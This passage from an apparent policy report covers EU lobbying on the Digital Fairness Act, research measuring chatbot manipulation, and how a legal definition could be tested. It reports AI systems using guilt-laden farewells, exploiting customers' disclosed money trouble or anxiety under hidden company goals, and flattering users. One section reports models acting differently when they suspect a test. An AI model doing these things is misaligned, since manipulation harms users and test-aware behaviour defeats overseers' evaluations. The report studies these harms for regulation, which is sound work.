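Industry had even more opportunity to influence the Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission prepared for about two years. Corporate Europe Observatory (2026) lists 96 lobby meetings on the proposal. Industry representatives accounted for 83% of top Commission officials' meetings on the subject, and NGOs and trade unions for less than 14%, according to The Brussels Times' *US tech giants pressuring EU to keep us addicted to social media*. Campaigners' analysis of the EU register, reported in Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation*, shows that the digital industry's total spending on EU lobbying rose from €97 million in 2021 to €151 million in 2025.

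Meeting counts can mislead because a consumer federation at one meeting may represent dozens of organisations. DIGITALEUROPE (2026) disputes the Observatory's description of it as a voice for "Big Tech". It says that its members include 120 corporations and 43 national associations, that large technology companies are a small part of that membership, and that each member has one vote.

Industry's main objection to the Act was that it overlapped with existing law. DIGITALEUROPE (2025) listed the 2005 Directive on unfair commercial practices, the General Data Protection Regulation and Article 25 as existing rules against dark patterns. The European Tech Alliance (2026), whose members include Spotify and Booking, likewise said that the legal tools already existed and that authorities should apply them consistently. Their point about enforcement was reasonable, but the three laws overlap less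 than the list suggests, because Article 25 does not apply to practices covered by the other two.

The Commission proposed a general ban on dark patterns anyway. Its own evidence included an impact assessment which, as Domínguez de Olazábal notes, estimates that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion a year in harm to consumers, counting lost time. Some business groups did not oppose all new rules. Ecommerce Europe, EuroCommerce and Independent Retail Europe asked legislators to focus on enforcement and genuine gaps in the law, and to avoid unnecessary burdens on compliant companies.

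#### The parts that shrank

Lobbying is a more plausible explanation for two narrower cuts: disabling addictive features by default, and a general ban on advertising that exploits vulnerabilities. Corporate Europe Observatory found that the Commission was considering the first in early 2025, and that Snap, TikTok, Meta and Google all pushed back against restrictions on such features. The published proposal instead leaves users to switch the features off.

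Neither cut made a definition clearer, and both protect social media companies' business model of keeping people watching and showing them personalised advertisements. SOMO describes a similar result in the Digital Services Act, where lawmakers gave up a full ban on advertising based on tracking. During that debate, Google paid for a study estimating that limits on personalised advertisements could reduce the EU's GDP by €76 billion to €106 billion a year.

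Still, the Commission may have independently shared the companies' concerns about their business models. It also resisted pressure on a related point by broadening the definition of a "transactional decision" in its proposal, another option under consideration in early 2025.

#### Objections that the legislators can still answer

*Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules* (Peters, 2026) sets out the objections CCIA Europe made on the day the Commission published the proposal. CCIA Europe is a trade association whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta. It calls the definition of vulnerable consumers "vague, dynamic, and subjective" and fears that companies would have to monitor users to find out who is vulnerable. The Commission partly addressed the concern about monitoring in its rules on personalised advertising and prices, which do not require traders to collect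 extra data to identify vulnerable consumers. It could add the same assurance to the general definition.

CCIA Europe also warns that the ban on repeatedly asking people to reconsider a choice could cover reminders to turn on multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in. This is a real drafting problem, but the Parliament and the Council could easily solve it by limiting the ban to requests made for commercial gain, as India did in its rule on nagging. Vagueness would be a good explanation for that change, but not for deleting the ban altogether, because a clearer text would have been available.

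## What do current AI evaluations of manipulation measure?

To enforce any of these laws against a chatbot, an authority needs evidence of what the chatbot does and how people respond. Researchers call the first propensity and the second efficacy, and measure them separately. If a chatbot acts hurt with nine in ten departing customers but only one in a hundred stays because of it, its propensity is high and its efficacy is low. An authority applying a list of forbidden techniques, like India's, mainly needs evidence of propensity, while one applying the AI Act's effect standard needs evidence of efficacy too. Developers who sign the EU's Code of Practice have to test for manipulation but can choose among methods that measure quite different things.

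### Scoring a model's replies

The cheapest tests send a model a fixed set of prompts and use other models to score the replies. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, March 2025) is a benchmark of 660 prompts in six categories: brand bias (favouring the developer's own products), user retention (fostering a sense of friendship), sycophancy (dishonestly confirming the user's beliefs), posing as a person, producing harmful content, and "sneaking" (changing the meaning of a text that the user wanted rephrased).

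They sent each prompt once to 14 models from five companies, all released in 2024 or earlier. Three of those models also served as judges. On average, the judges found a dark pattern in 48% of replies. The rate ranged from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. Sneaking was the most common pattern, at 79%, and sycophancy the least common, at 13%.

These percentages are hard to translate into legal terms because the prompts are designed to provoke the behaviour. In one user-retention prompt, the user describes a terrible day and writes "i could really use a friend right now". A warm reply may count as a dark pattern, so Llama 3 70B's score of 97% in this category does not show how often it would discourage users from leaving. The harmful-content category includes requests for a persuasive essay in favour of starvation diets. Writing one is dangerous, but it does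 not manipulate the user who asked for it.

The benchmark also has no category for confirm shaming, which Kran and colleagues think may be common in models that promote subscriptions. They tested models without the private instructions that companies add to their products. A model that scored well could therefore still act hurt if a subscription company told it to retain customers. *DarkPatterns-LLM* (December 2025), another benchmark, has 401 examples in seven categories of harm and covers six models, but a reply that could cause harm is not evidence that anyone was harmed.

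*CogManip*, from June 2026, tests models in four-turn conversations instead of with single prompts. GPT-4o played the user in 1,000 scenarios, each with a profile of the user's psychological weaknesses and an instruction that only the tested model could see. GPT-4o also acted as judge, rating 15 strategies from 0 to 10. Of the 13 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek V3.2 had average totals above 30 out of 150. GPT-5.4 is about as capable but scored lower, which suggests that capability alone does not determine how manipulative a model is.

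Two of the most confrontational strategies, denying facts and refusing to back down, never appeared in the 13,000 conversations, while flattering users' feelings was among the most frequent. A blacklist limited to blatant tactics would therefore miss most of what these models did.

The judge could also read reasoning that the tested models wrote before replying, which was hidden from the user. This gives some evidence of intent, which most benchmarks lack. The simulated user's resistance fell as manipulation scores rose, with a correlation of −0.89, and emotional blackmail was the strategy most strongly linked to this drop. This evidence of an effect is weaker, because GPT-4o playing a lonely or anxious person may not give in to the same things as a real one.

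### Giving the model something to sell

A benchmark closer to the cancellation case appeared in November 2026. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested 15 models as customer-service assistants in 540 everyday situations. They proceeded in three steps:

1. They asked the model 20 times to choose between two options, and kept the situation only if at least 80% of its clear answers agreed.
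2. They instructed the model to get the customer to take the other option.
3. They compared its replies to customers who mentioned a vulnerability with its replies to customers who said the opposite, such as "Money is not an issue for me right now."

In one scenario, an airline customer very short of money asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The model recommended the refund all 20 times when it was given no goal. When instructed to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher "considering how tight things are right now".

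All the models except GPT-6.1 Sol followed such instructions. The nine open-source models promoted the company's option in 13.9% of replies when given no goal and in 54.1% when given one. When the instruction also offered the model points for success and told it to think about the customer's wants and fears, the share rose to 69.3%. GPT-6.1 Sol never promoted the company's option in more than 2.1% of replies.

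Promoting an option can be ordinary salesmanship, so Jiang and colleagues separately counted replies that used what the customer had disclosed as a reason to choose the option or as pressure to do so. In the open-source models, the company's goal increased such replies by 6.7 percentage points more for anxious customers than for calm ones, and by 10.4 points more for customers short of money than for those who weren't. The increase was no larger for customers with nobody to talk to than for others, and it was slightly smaller for those who said they understood little than for those who claimed some knowledge.

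This benchmark provides evidence about protected persons, an element that most tests ignore. The AI Act's second ban might cover the customer who is short of money, but probably not one who is anxious about a decision. The benchmark also shows what the model would have advised without the goal. The counterfactual in the AI Act and the 2005 Directive is instead what the customer would have decided, which the benchmark doesn't measure because no customer read the replies.

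### Experiments with people

Only an experiment with people can measure efficacy directly. In March 2026 Akbulut and colleagues published nine experiments with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, who discussed public policy, investments or food supplements with Gemini 3 Pro. Each participant first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. A third of them turned over cards with one-sided information. The others chatted with the model, which had a hidden goal of moving their opinion in one direction. The researchers told it to use particular manipulative techniques in one version and not to deceive anyone in the other. Afterwards participants gave their opinion again and could act on it, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

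The model had its largest effect on investments. Among people who had favoured the other fund, 65% switched after talking to the version with manipulative instructions and 62% after talking to the version without them, compared with 35% of those who read the cards. For supplements, the figures were 55%, 41% and 46%. The cards in the supplement experiment were reviews by other users, which may have made them unusually persuasive. The measured effect of a chatbot therefore depends on what it is compared with. The same problem arises when a statute refers to what someone would "otherwise" have decided.

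The policy conversations measured both propensity and efficacy. A judge model checked replies for eight techniques, including appeals to guilt and false urgency, and found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the version with manipulative instructions and 8.8% from the other. Yet participants were not significantly more likely to change sides or sign a petition after talking to the more manipulative version. Appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change, while maligning other groups was associated with more. These are correlations, and a model may turn to guilt when a participant is already resisting. Still, an authority cannot infer the size of a system's effect from how often its messages are manipulative.

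Akbulut and colleagues also gathered some indirect evidence about participants' awareness by asking whether the chatbot's main priority had been to help them make the best decision for themselves. In the investment experiments the average answer was about 3.8 out of 5, although the model had been pursuing a concealed goal. The experiments were designed not to harm participants. The funds and supplements were fictitious, the stakes were at most a few dollars, and moving someone towards the safer fund might have helped them.

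Results from one country may not hold in another. Indian participants responded differently from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. A European authority would therefore need some European data.

Simulated users do not solve this problem. When the researchers replaced human participants with a language model, the share of manipulative replies about policy rose from 8.8% to 22.3% without manipulative instructions, and from 30.3% to 64.5% with them. The researchers attribute the difference to how simulated participants interact. Scores from benchmarks such as *CogManip* may therefore overstate how often a model would manipulate real people, though they can still be useful for comparing models.

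### What a persuasion test leaves undecided

The largest experiments measure persuasion broadly, as any change of opinion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) recruited 76,977 British adults to discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, including GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, that had been instructed to persuade them. Opinions moved by 8.3 percentage points when the model was told only to be as persuasive as possible, and by 10.6 points when it was told to concentrate on facts and evidence. In the experiment that included a follow-up, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later.

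These numbers show that the models had an effect, but not whether it came from persuasion or manipulation. A participant who moved ten points because of good evidence she had never heard before would add as much to the score as one who moved ten points because of invented statistics.

Hackenburg and colleagues partly separated the two by fact-checking 466,769 of the models' claims. The more claims a model made, the more persuasive it tended to be, but the most persuasive models and instructions tended to produce less accurate claims. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was told to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions.

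When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it made more false claims without becoming significantly more persuasive. The inaccuracy may therefore be a by-product of making so many claims, rather than the cause of the persuasion. This matters for a legal test because an authority could prove that a chatbot made false statements and that its users changed their minds, without showing that the false statements changed them.

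Personalisation had little effect. Giving the models information about a participant added less than half a percentage point on average, and never more than one. This is some evidence against the Code of Practice's view that personalised targeting is a main route to manipulation. But the experiments used political arguments and did not try to exploit anyone's distress or debts.

A June 2026 follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues), makes the legal problem harder. It compared newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The models moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had researched the topics in advance. When the researchers limited a model to human writing speed and message length, it only matched debaters who had received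 extra coaching. The models' advantage seems to have come from supplying more information, faster.

A persuasion score cannot settle whether someone was manipulated, because it doesn't measure whether she could still weigh what she was reading. Few judges would call a debater manipulative for knowing more facts, but they might think differently if the other person received almost 300 words in reply to each message and had no time to check any of them.

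The same researchers also measured a real decision, whether to donate one's own money to Save the Children. The AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate. The donors lost money, but a gift to a children's charity is hard to count as the kind of harm that the AI Act requires.

### Audits of companion apps

An audit examines a product as its customers receive it, including the instructions that benchmarks leave out. In their 2025 audit of companion apps, De Freitas and colleagues collected 200 replies to a goodbye from each of six apps. The apps differed greatly:

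| App | Replies with a manipulative tactic |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The often quoted average of 37% leaves out Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, and falls to 31% when Flourish is included. Flourish's rate of zero shows regulators that a company can offer a companion app without the messages the audit counted as manipulative. The differences between apps do not prove that anyone at the other companies intended to manipulate users, since the audit covered replies and not the decisions behind them.

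In a separate experiment with 1,161 adults, the researchers tested whether such messages make people stay longer. Participants stayed for an average of 16 seconds after a neutral goodbye, 42 seconds after the chatbot wrote "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!", and 98 seconds after it said it wanted to tell them one more thing.

The appeal to stay resembles the hurt message in the cancellation case, but guilt did not explain the appeal's effect. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which participants had replied to a manipulative goodbye. About three-quarters of them repeated that they were leaving, and many were just being polite. Most therefore still left, but later. A similar delay in cancelling a subscription might cost a customer nothing, unless it made her give up.

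In another experiment, 1,137 adults each read one of the farewells. They rated all five tactics more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. But the promise of one more thing, which had kept people longest, made them no more inclined to abandon the app or complain about it. An authority that relied on complaints might overlook the most effective tactic. The experiment provides some evidence about awareness, but the participants only read a short exchange, and they were not the people whose behaviour the researchers had measured.

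### From tests to real conversations

The simulated users in the audit always said goodbye, but real users often just close the app. De Freitas and colleagues found a goodbye in 23.2% of real conversations with the older chatbot Cleverbot and 11.5% of those with Flourish. If users of the other five apps say goodbye at similar rates, a manipulative farewell would appear in about 4% to 9% of their conversations. The estimate is rough because heavy users say goodbye more often and an app may use the same tactics at other moments.

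Measuring manipulation across many real conversations would require software that can recognise it. Jiang and colleagues trained detectors that identified exploitative replies with 79% accuracy from the reply's text alone. Guessing would have scored 50%, since half of the test replies were exploitative. General-purpose models without special training averaged at most 62%.

In practice such replies may be much rarer. If one reply in twenty were exploitative and a detector made both kinds of error equally often, about five out of six of its alarms would be false. Such a detector could help an investigator choose which conversations to read, but it could not prove a violation. The detectors also did worse on kinds of vulnerability missing from their training data. When a company told its assistant to hide the goal, a detector trained only on open goals could hardly tell whether the company or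 the model was behind a recommendation. This would be a serious weakness under a law that requires intent.

Developers have access to the conversations and publish some test results in system cards or model cards, the reports that accompany new models. Google's 2025 card for Gemini 3 Pro included early results from the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues. A score for Gemini 3 Pro does not carry over to newer models, but system cards from the second half of 2026 may contain results for them.

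### Do raters agree on what is manipulative?

All measures of propensity depend on a person or a model deciding which messages count as manipulative. Researchers usually report agreement between raters on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Source | What the raters judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Kran and colleagues, March 2025 | Six dark patterns, models against people | 0.70 to 0.75 |
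| De Freitas and colleagues, August 2025 | Tactics in farewells, two researchers | 0.91 to 1 |
| Akbulut and colleagues, March 2026 | Difficult cases of eight techniques, experts against a model | 0.15 |
| Akbulut and colleagues, March 2026 | The same, experts against laypeople | −0.05 |
| Jiang and colleagues, November 2026 | Whether a reply promotes an option, two people | 0.90 |
| Jiang and colleagues, November 2026 | Whether it exploits a disclosure, two people | 0.69 |

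Raters agree most on concrete questions. Two people can easily tell whether an assistant recommends the voucher, but they disagree more about whether it is exploiting the customer's poverty. Agreeing on a general rating of manipulation may be harder still. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of hidden incentives in chatbot conversations, two trained annotators rated 17 conversations from 1 to 5 and gave the same score to only 35% of them, although their agreement on the scale above was 0.61. Fact-checking is more reliable. In the 2025 persuasion experiments, a model's accuracy ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

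These figures support legislators who prefer lists of specific practices to a general ban. However, the near-perfect agreement about farewells is less impressive than it looks, because the two raters had helped devise the categories and the analysis included only the replies on which they agreed.

High agreement rates can also be misleading. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the same answer as human raters on 89% of Kran and colleagues' sycophancy labels, but its agreement beyond chance was only 0.27. Sycophancy was rare in that benchmark, so two raters who almost always answered "no" would agree most of the time.

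The results from Akbulut and colleagues are the most troubling for a court. Their judge model was right about 95% of the time on clear examples, but only 57% of the time on a set made up largely of borderline ones, which are the kind companies are most likely to litigate. On a small sample of borderline examples, experts agreed with laypeople no more often than chance, and with the model slightly more often. A court that applies an average-consumer standard might therefore reach a different result from one that relies on expert witnesses.

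### Models that recognise a test

A low score may also be misleading if the model detected the test, as with the deceptive system that the Commission describes in its guidelines on the AI Act. *Training Natural Schemers* (October 2026), a paper on models that act differently when there are signs that nobody is supervising them, treats test awareness as an ongoing problem for this kind of research.

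The researchers looked for signs in the models' written reasoning that they were aware of being tested, and also asked the models directly. On one outside benchmark, the original model and a comparison model expressed suspicion of being tested in 6% to 23% of episodes, compared with at most 1% for a model trained for the study. But a model's reasoning reveals only the suspicions it writes down, so a low figure does not prove that the model was unaware of the test.

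This research was not about manipulation, so it does not show that models hide manipulation in the same way. The risk is probably greatest for benchmarks with artificial prompts. In one *DarkBench* prompt, the user asks the model to confirm that the Earth is flat, which is a good clue that the conversation is a test. An audit of an ordinary app gives fewer clues, although a model might still detect that another model is playing the customer.

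### Awareness, decision and harm together

To enforce the AI Act against subliminal techniques, an authority needs evidence about all three. The table shows which of the seven elements each main test measures.

| Test | Technique | Awareness | Intent | Effect on the decision | Harm | Protected persons | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DarkBench* | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | General chat |
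| *CogManip* | Yes | No | Partly, from written reasoning | Simulated users only | No | Simulated weaknesses | Advice and emotional support |
| Jiang and colleagues | Yes | No | Researchers set the goal | No | No | Distress, money trouble, little knowledge, isolation | Customer service |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Yes, for policy | Indirectly | Researchers set the goal | Yes | No | No | Policy, investments, supplements |
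| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Strategy and accuracy | No | Researchers set the goal | On opinions | No | No | Politics |
| De Freitas and colleagues | Yes | In a separate experiment | No | On time in the chat | No | No | Companion apps |

None of these tests covers all three. An experiment by Sabour and others, which Jiang and colleagues describe, comes closest. Participants took advice from GPT-4o, which had a hidden objective. Their odds of choosing the inferior option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the adviser as helpful. The experiment therefore included a change in decisions and a modest form of harm, the worse choice, and the ratings suggest that participants had not noticed what was happening.

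Even this evidence would fall short of the AI Act's threshold. People who find an adviser helpful are not necessarily unaware of its influence, and a poor choice in an experiment is not significant harm. An authority would have to get evidence of such harm from outside the laboratory, such as complaints, medical records or a company's own data.

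## Can a legal definition of manipulation be turned into a test?

An authority can test most elements of a legal definition of manipulation, but only after somebody decides what to compare and how large an effect must be to count. Existing evaluations each measure a few of the elements, and an investigator could combine their methods in one study of a single product. A chatbot that acts hurt when a customer tries to cancel would be a convenient subject because it is easy to record whether the customer keeps the subscription.

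### From legal elements to measurements

| Element | What an investigator can observe | In the cancellation case |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | Messages that match a coded list | Share of conversations with a guilt appeal |
| Awareness | Whether the effect survives a warning | Customers who stay, with and without a notice about the chatbot's purpose |
| Intent | Instructions, training objectives, knowledge of earlier results | An instruction to retain customers, or a report showing that guilt works |
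| Effect on the decision | A randomised comparison with a neutral version | Difference in the share who stay |
| Harm | Losses, regret, or reversal after full information | Fees paid before customers change their minds |
| Protected persons | Separate results for each group | Customers who mention debt or bereavement |
| Scope | Nothing to measure, since this is a legal question | Who runs the chatbot and what it sells |

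A coded list needs entries that two people would apply in the same way. The practices in the Commission's 2025 consultation, which Osborne Clarke summarises, are a possible starting point. They include click fatigue (forcing consumers through too many steps), nagging, and creating a false impression that there is no alternative to the trader's preferred option. Franklin and colleagues list forms of deception specific to AI systems, such as misrepresenting the system's goals or giving incomplete information about its abilities. Some of these entries must be more precise before anyone can code them. For example, "too many steps" needs a number, and "nagging" needs a limit on the number of requests.

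Awareness is harder to observe. Under the broad definition of subliminal techniques that Franklin and colleagues prefer, an investigator would check separately whether people noticed the attempt to influence them, understood how it worked and recognised its effect on them. A questionnaire can help with the first two, but people are poor judges of what changed their minds. An investigator can also test awareness indirectly by warning people about the influence. If it then stops working, it probably depended on their not knowing about it.

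To assess intent, the investigator can read the company's instructions to the model, find out what its training rewarded and ask whether managers had seen earlier results. The investigator can also run the same thousand cancellation requests through the model twice, with and without the instruction to retain customers. If guilt appeals appear in 40% of replies with the instruction and 1% without it, the instruction is responsible. Franklin and colleagues similarly distinguish a systematic pattern from behaviour that arises by chance. This part of the study needs no human participants.

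Harm includes lost money and time, but customers may disagree about whether they lost anything. It is better to measure what they do after receiving a full explanation and a free way to leave than to ask whether they enjoy the service. As Domínguez de Olazábal argues, people can enjoy a service without wanting the company to keep testing how to hold them there longer than they intended.

### A worked example

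All the numbers in this example are invented. A company charges $15 a month, and 3,000 customers ask its chatbot to cancel. A computer randomly assigns each customer to one of three versions of the chatbot. The first processes the request neutrally. The second says it is hurt that the customer is leaving. The third sends the same message after a warning that the company set up the chatbot to retain customers.

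| Version | Customers | Keep the subscription | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |
| Guilt | 1,000 | 290 | 29% |
| Guilt after a warning | 1,000 | 210 | 21% |

Because chance decided who met which version, the difference between the first two groups is an estimate of what the guilt appeal did. It is 9 percentage points. To see how far luck could have affected this figure, the investigator calculates its standard error:

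√(0.20 × 0.80 / 1,000 + 0.29 × 0.71 / 1,000) ≈ 0.019, or 1.9 points

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about 5.3 to 12.7 points, so an effect of zero is well outside it. If the investigator repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true effect.

The experiment measures an effect on a group, but a statute may refer to a decision that "the person" would not otherwise have taken. About 200 of the 290 customers who stayed would have stayed anyway, and nobody can tell which ones. If the message drove nobody away, the chance that it changed the decision of any given customer who stayed is 90 in 290, or 31%. A customer suing alone would usually have to show that the message more likely than not changed her decision, so this experiment would not be enough. An authority that has to prove only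 a likely effect on customers in general would have a strong case.

#### What the warning changes

With the warning, the share who stay falls from 29% to 21%. This 8-point drop has an interval of about 4.2 to 11.8, so the warning almost certainly made a difference. The gap between the warned group and the neutral group is 1 point, with an interval from −2.5 to 4.5, so the warning may have removed the whole effect or left up to half of it.

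A warning that a company wants to keep your money may make you more determined to leave, whatever the chatbot says next, so these results don't show that the guilt appeal worked only because customers didn't know its purpose. The experiment needs a fourth group that receives the warning and then the neutral chatbot. If 20% of them stay, the warning removed nearly all of the guilt appeal's effect. If only 12% stay, the guilt appeal still added 9 points among people who had read the warning, and its influence was not hidden in the relevant sense.

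#### Adding harm

A month later, the company explains the experiment to everyone in the first two groups who stayed, and offers to cancel and refund the month's fee. Suppose 30 of the 200 customers in the neutral group accept, as do 93 of the 290 who saw the guilt appeal. If 200 of those 290 behave like the neutral group, they account for 30 of the 93 acceptances, and the other 63 come from the 90 people who stayed because of the guilt appeal.

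About 70% of the 90 additional customers therefore reversed their decision. Before the refund, the guilt appeal had cost the 90 customers $1,350 in total, or $945 if only those who changed their minds count as having lost anything. The other 27 may be glad they stayed, or may not have bothered to answer.

### The same result under five laws

Suppose the company sells only its own subscriptions and the authority proves everything above.

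| Law | Does the 9-point effect matter? | Likely result | What could change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Yes, as evidence of distortion | No violation, because the harm is too small | The customer hands over her savings |
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | No | The article does not apply | A social network uses guilt to stop a user reporting a threat |
| Proposed Digital Fairness Act, Article 10 | Yes | Probably a violation, if legislators adopt the text | A court decides that the average consumer would ignore the message |
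| California's privacy definition | Yes, as evidence of a "substantial effect" | Possibly a dark pattern, but there is no consent to invalidate | The message gets her to agree to the sale of her data |
| Texas HB 149 | No | No violation | The company intends the chatbot to encourage self-harm |

The effect could decide the outcome under only one of the five definitions. Under the Texas definition and Article 25, the authority didn't need to run the experiment, because the purpose of the message and the kind of business determine the outcome, which would be the same even if every customer had stayed.

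Under the AI Act, the experiment would help the authority show that the system materially distorted customers' behavior. The Commission's guidelines exclude minor influence without giving a percentage, but a court might well consider 9 points enough. The authority would still fail to show significant harm. The Future of Privacy Forum describes an example from the guidelines in which a therapeutic chatbot exploits the limited intellectual capacities of people with cognitive disabilities to get them to buy expensive medical products. With customers like these, a system with the same 9-point effect could violate the Act's second ban, on exploiting vulnerabilities, if the purchases caused significant harm.

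Under the proposed Digital Fairness Act, the two sides would argue about distortion. The authority would point out that the number of customers who stayed rose by 45%. The company would reply that 71% still left, so the average consumer resisted. Both figures are correct, so a judge would have to decide which should carry more weight.

A separate part of the European Commission's proposal might make the dispute unnecessary. Companies would have to let consumers cancel online in a few clicks, and consumers would keep a right to reach a human. If the chatbot holds up a cancellation until the customer answers its plea, the authority could count the steps needed to cancel instead of measuring how guilt affected the customer.

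California's definition comes closest to describing the experiment's result. But the privacy law uses it mainly to decide whether consent is valid, so an authority could prove that the message was a dark pattern and still have no remedy for the unwanted fee.

### A list and an effect test

The five laws disagree mostly because of what each legislature wanted to regulate, and better measurement will not remove that disagreement. It could still help a legislature that wants to ban commercial manipulation whatever the size of the loss. A candidate definition might read:

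> A trader may not use a technique on the list. A trader also may not use any other message or design that raises the share of consumers who make the choice the trader profits from by at least five percentage points compared with a neutral version, if (a) most of the increase disappears when consumers know how the message or design works, or (b) most of the additional consumers reverse their choice once they have full information and a free way to do so.

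The list would name guilt appeals, so the hurt message would violate the first part without any experiment. The message would also violate the second part. The lower end of the interval, 5.3 points, is just above the threshold, and about 70% of the additional customers reversed their decision. Condition (a) probably holds too, though that depends on the results from the fourth group.

The two conditions are meant to protect persuasion. Suppose the chatbot truthfully offers a one-third discount on an annual plan and 35% of customers stay, an effect of 15 points. That is a larger effect than the hurt message has, so a threshold alone could not ban the message without also banning the discount. But a warning about the chatbot's purpose should not make a real discount much less attractive, and few customers should want to undo the deal after a full explanation, so the offer would remain legal.

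This definition has practical advantages. It does not require proof of intent, and a court would not have to decide which emotions are appropriate. Companies would know in advance what evidence counts. An enforcer could use the list to handle familiar tricks with little effort and save experiments for new ones that the list would miss.

A list may still miss the underlying problem. The DSA Observatory's policy brief argues that the law should address the root cause "rather than isolated symptoms". It identifies that cause as design that subordinates users to a provider's commercial interests. The effect test partly meets this objection because it covers any design with the specified result. But it would allow a company to subordinate its users through a series of small changes, each with an effect of four points.

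#### Is five points the right threshold?

Any threshold is partly arbitrary. Raising the share of customers who stay from 2% to 7% more than triples it, while raising it from 50% to 55% is a modest change, but the definition treats both alike. The threshold also ignores the number of people affected. A company with ten million departing customers a year could legally keep 400,000 of them with a technique that raises the share who stay by four percentage points. Legislators could add a lower threshold for very large companies, as some platform laws do for other duties.

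An average can also hide a severe effect on a few people. If guilt adds 30 percentage points among the tenth of customers who are recently bereaved and nothing among the rest, the overall effect is only 3 points. With about 100 bereaved customers in each group, and shares of 20% and 50%, the interval for their effect would run from about 17 to 43 points, so the effect would be easy to detect. The investigator should name such groups before seeing the results, because anyone who examines twenty groups can expect to find about one apparent effect by chance.

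Enforcing a threshold also requires large experiments. Suppose the true effect is 9 points and the authority has to show that the whole 95% interval lies above 5. It would succeed about 55% of the time with 1,000 people in each group, and about 99% of the time with 4,000. A local gym has too few departing members for an experiment of either size, so in practice small businesses would be regulated mainly through the list, or a regulator would have to test the chatbot software that many of them share.

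### Influence that people notice

Some people recognise a guilt appeal and still give in. If 28% of the warned customers had stayed instead of 21%, the warning would have made hardly any difference. Under a law that defined manipulation as hidden influence, the message would then count as persuasion. Recital 29 of the AI Act avoids this by covering techniques that people notice but cannot resist.

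Condition (b) is meant for these cases. A truthful discount and an irresistible plea may both still work after a warning, but people are more likely to undo the decision they made under pressure. The measure is imperfect because some customers will defend a bad decision to avoid admitting a mistake, and others regret purchases that were honestly sold. Comparing reversals with those in the neutral group accounts for ordinary regret, but not for pride or inertia.

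Warnings create another difficulty if companies can use them as a defence. A company might display the notice permanently and argue that its customers have consented to the guilt. In the worked example this would be a fairly good outcome, since the notice nearly eliminates the effect, but in practice customers may stop reading it, as they did with cookie banners. Domínguez de Olazábal similarly argues that an off switch for addictive features should not become "a convenient defense for manipulation". An authority should therefore test the product with the notice after customers have had time to get used to it.

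### Harm that builds over months

An experiment on one cancellation takes minutes, but a companion app may change what its users want over several months. Franklin and colleagues distinguish the preferences people state from those they reveal by what they do, and an investigator could record both.

For example, new users could say at the start how much time they want to spend with the app and with friends. A computer would randomly assign them to the normal version or to one that the company had not trained to prolong conversations. After one, three and six months, the investigator would compare their answers, hours of use and contact with other people. The analysis has to include everyone assigned, even those who delete the app. Otherwise the study would compare only the people who liked each version enough to keep it.

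Neither condition in the candidate definition works well here. By the sixth month, a user may sincerely prefer the chatbot to her friends, so neither a warning nor a full explanation would change what she does. The system has also altered the preferences she would use to judge whether she regrets the change. Her answer from the first day predates that influence, but people are entitled to change their minds, and a shy person may have found something valuable. The randomised comparison can show that the app caused the change, but deciding whether the change is harmful takes a further judgement. Legislators could make that judgement more predictable by naming outcomes such as lost sleep, debt or withdrawal from other people.

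### Testing on people

A realistic test of manipulation has to manipulate some of its participants. If the investigator first tells participants that the study concerns guilt, they will behave like the warned group. Researchers usually get consent to a study described in general terms, limit the stakes, and explain the deception afterwards. In the worked example, refunding one month's fee to all the additional customers would cost $1,350. No comparable remedy exists for a depressed user whom a chatbot has discouraged from seeing friends, so an authority should not reproduce the most serious harms in an experiment.

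An authority may not have to run its own tests, because companies often test different versions of a message on their customers and keep the results. If it has the power to demand those records, it can learn the message's effect without exposing anyone else to it. The records also provide evidence of intent, because a manager who saw that a guilt-inducing message raised retention by 9 points and left it in place can no longer call the effect an accident. But the power to demand records also gives companies a reason to stop testing. Requiring them to test, and penalizing those that have no results, would reduce that incentive.

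Drafters would also have to reconcile this duty with rules on research. A ban on experiments without informed consent, like the one in the DETOUR Act, could keep a company from finding out whether its chatbot manipulates people, unless the law made an exception for supervised safety tests.

Simulated users avoid the ethical problem, and an investigator can use them to search thousands of conversations for techniques worth testing. But they are poor evidence of an effect on real customers, since earlier experiments found that models behaved differently with simulated participants. An investigator could reasonably search with simulations, then confirm the important findings with consenting adults or company records. If the simulated results repeatedly predict the human ones for a particular kind of message, an authority could rely on them more, but it would have to check this for each kind.

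### Gaming the test

Companies would adapt to a published list and a known threshold. They could replace "I'm hurt" with "I'll remember our time together", or use several techniques that each add four points. The authority should therefore compare the entire cancellation process with a neutral one, not just individual sentences. The proposed Digital Fairness Act's ban on circumvention would help with the reworded message, but someone would still have to decide whether the new wording circumvents the old entry.

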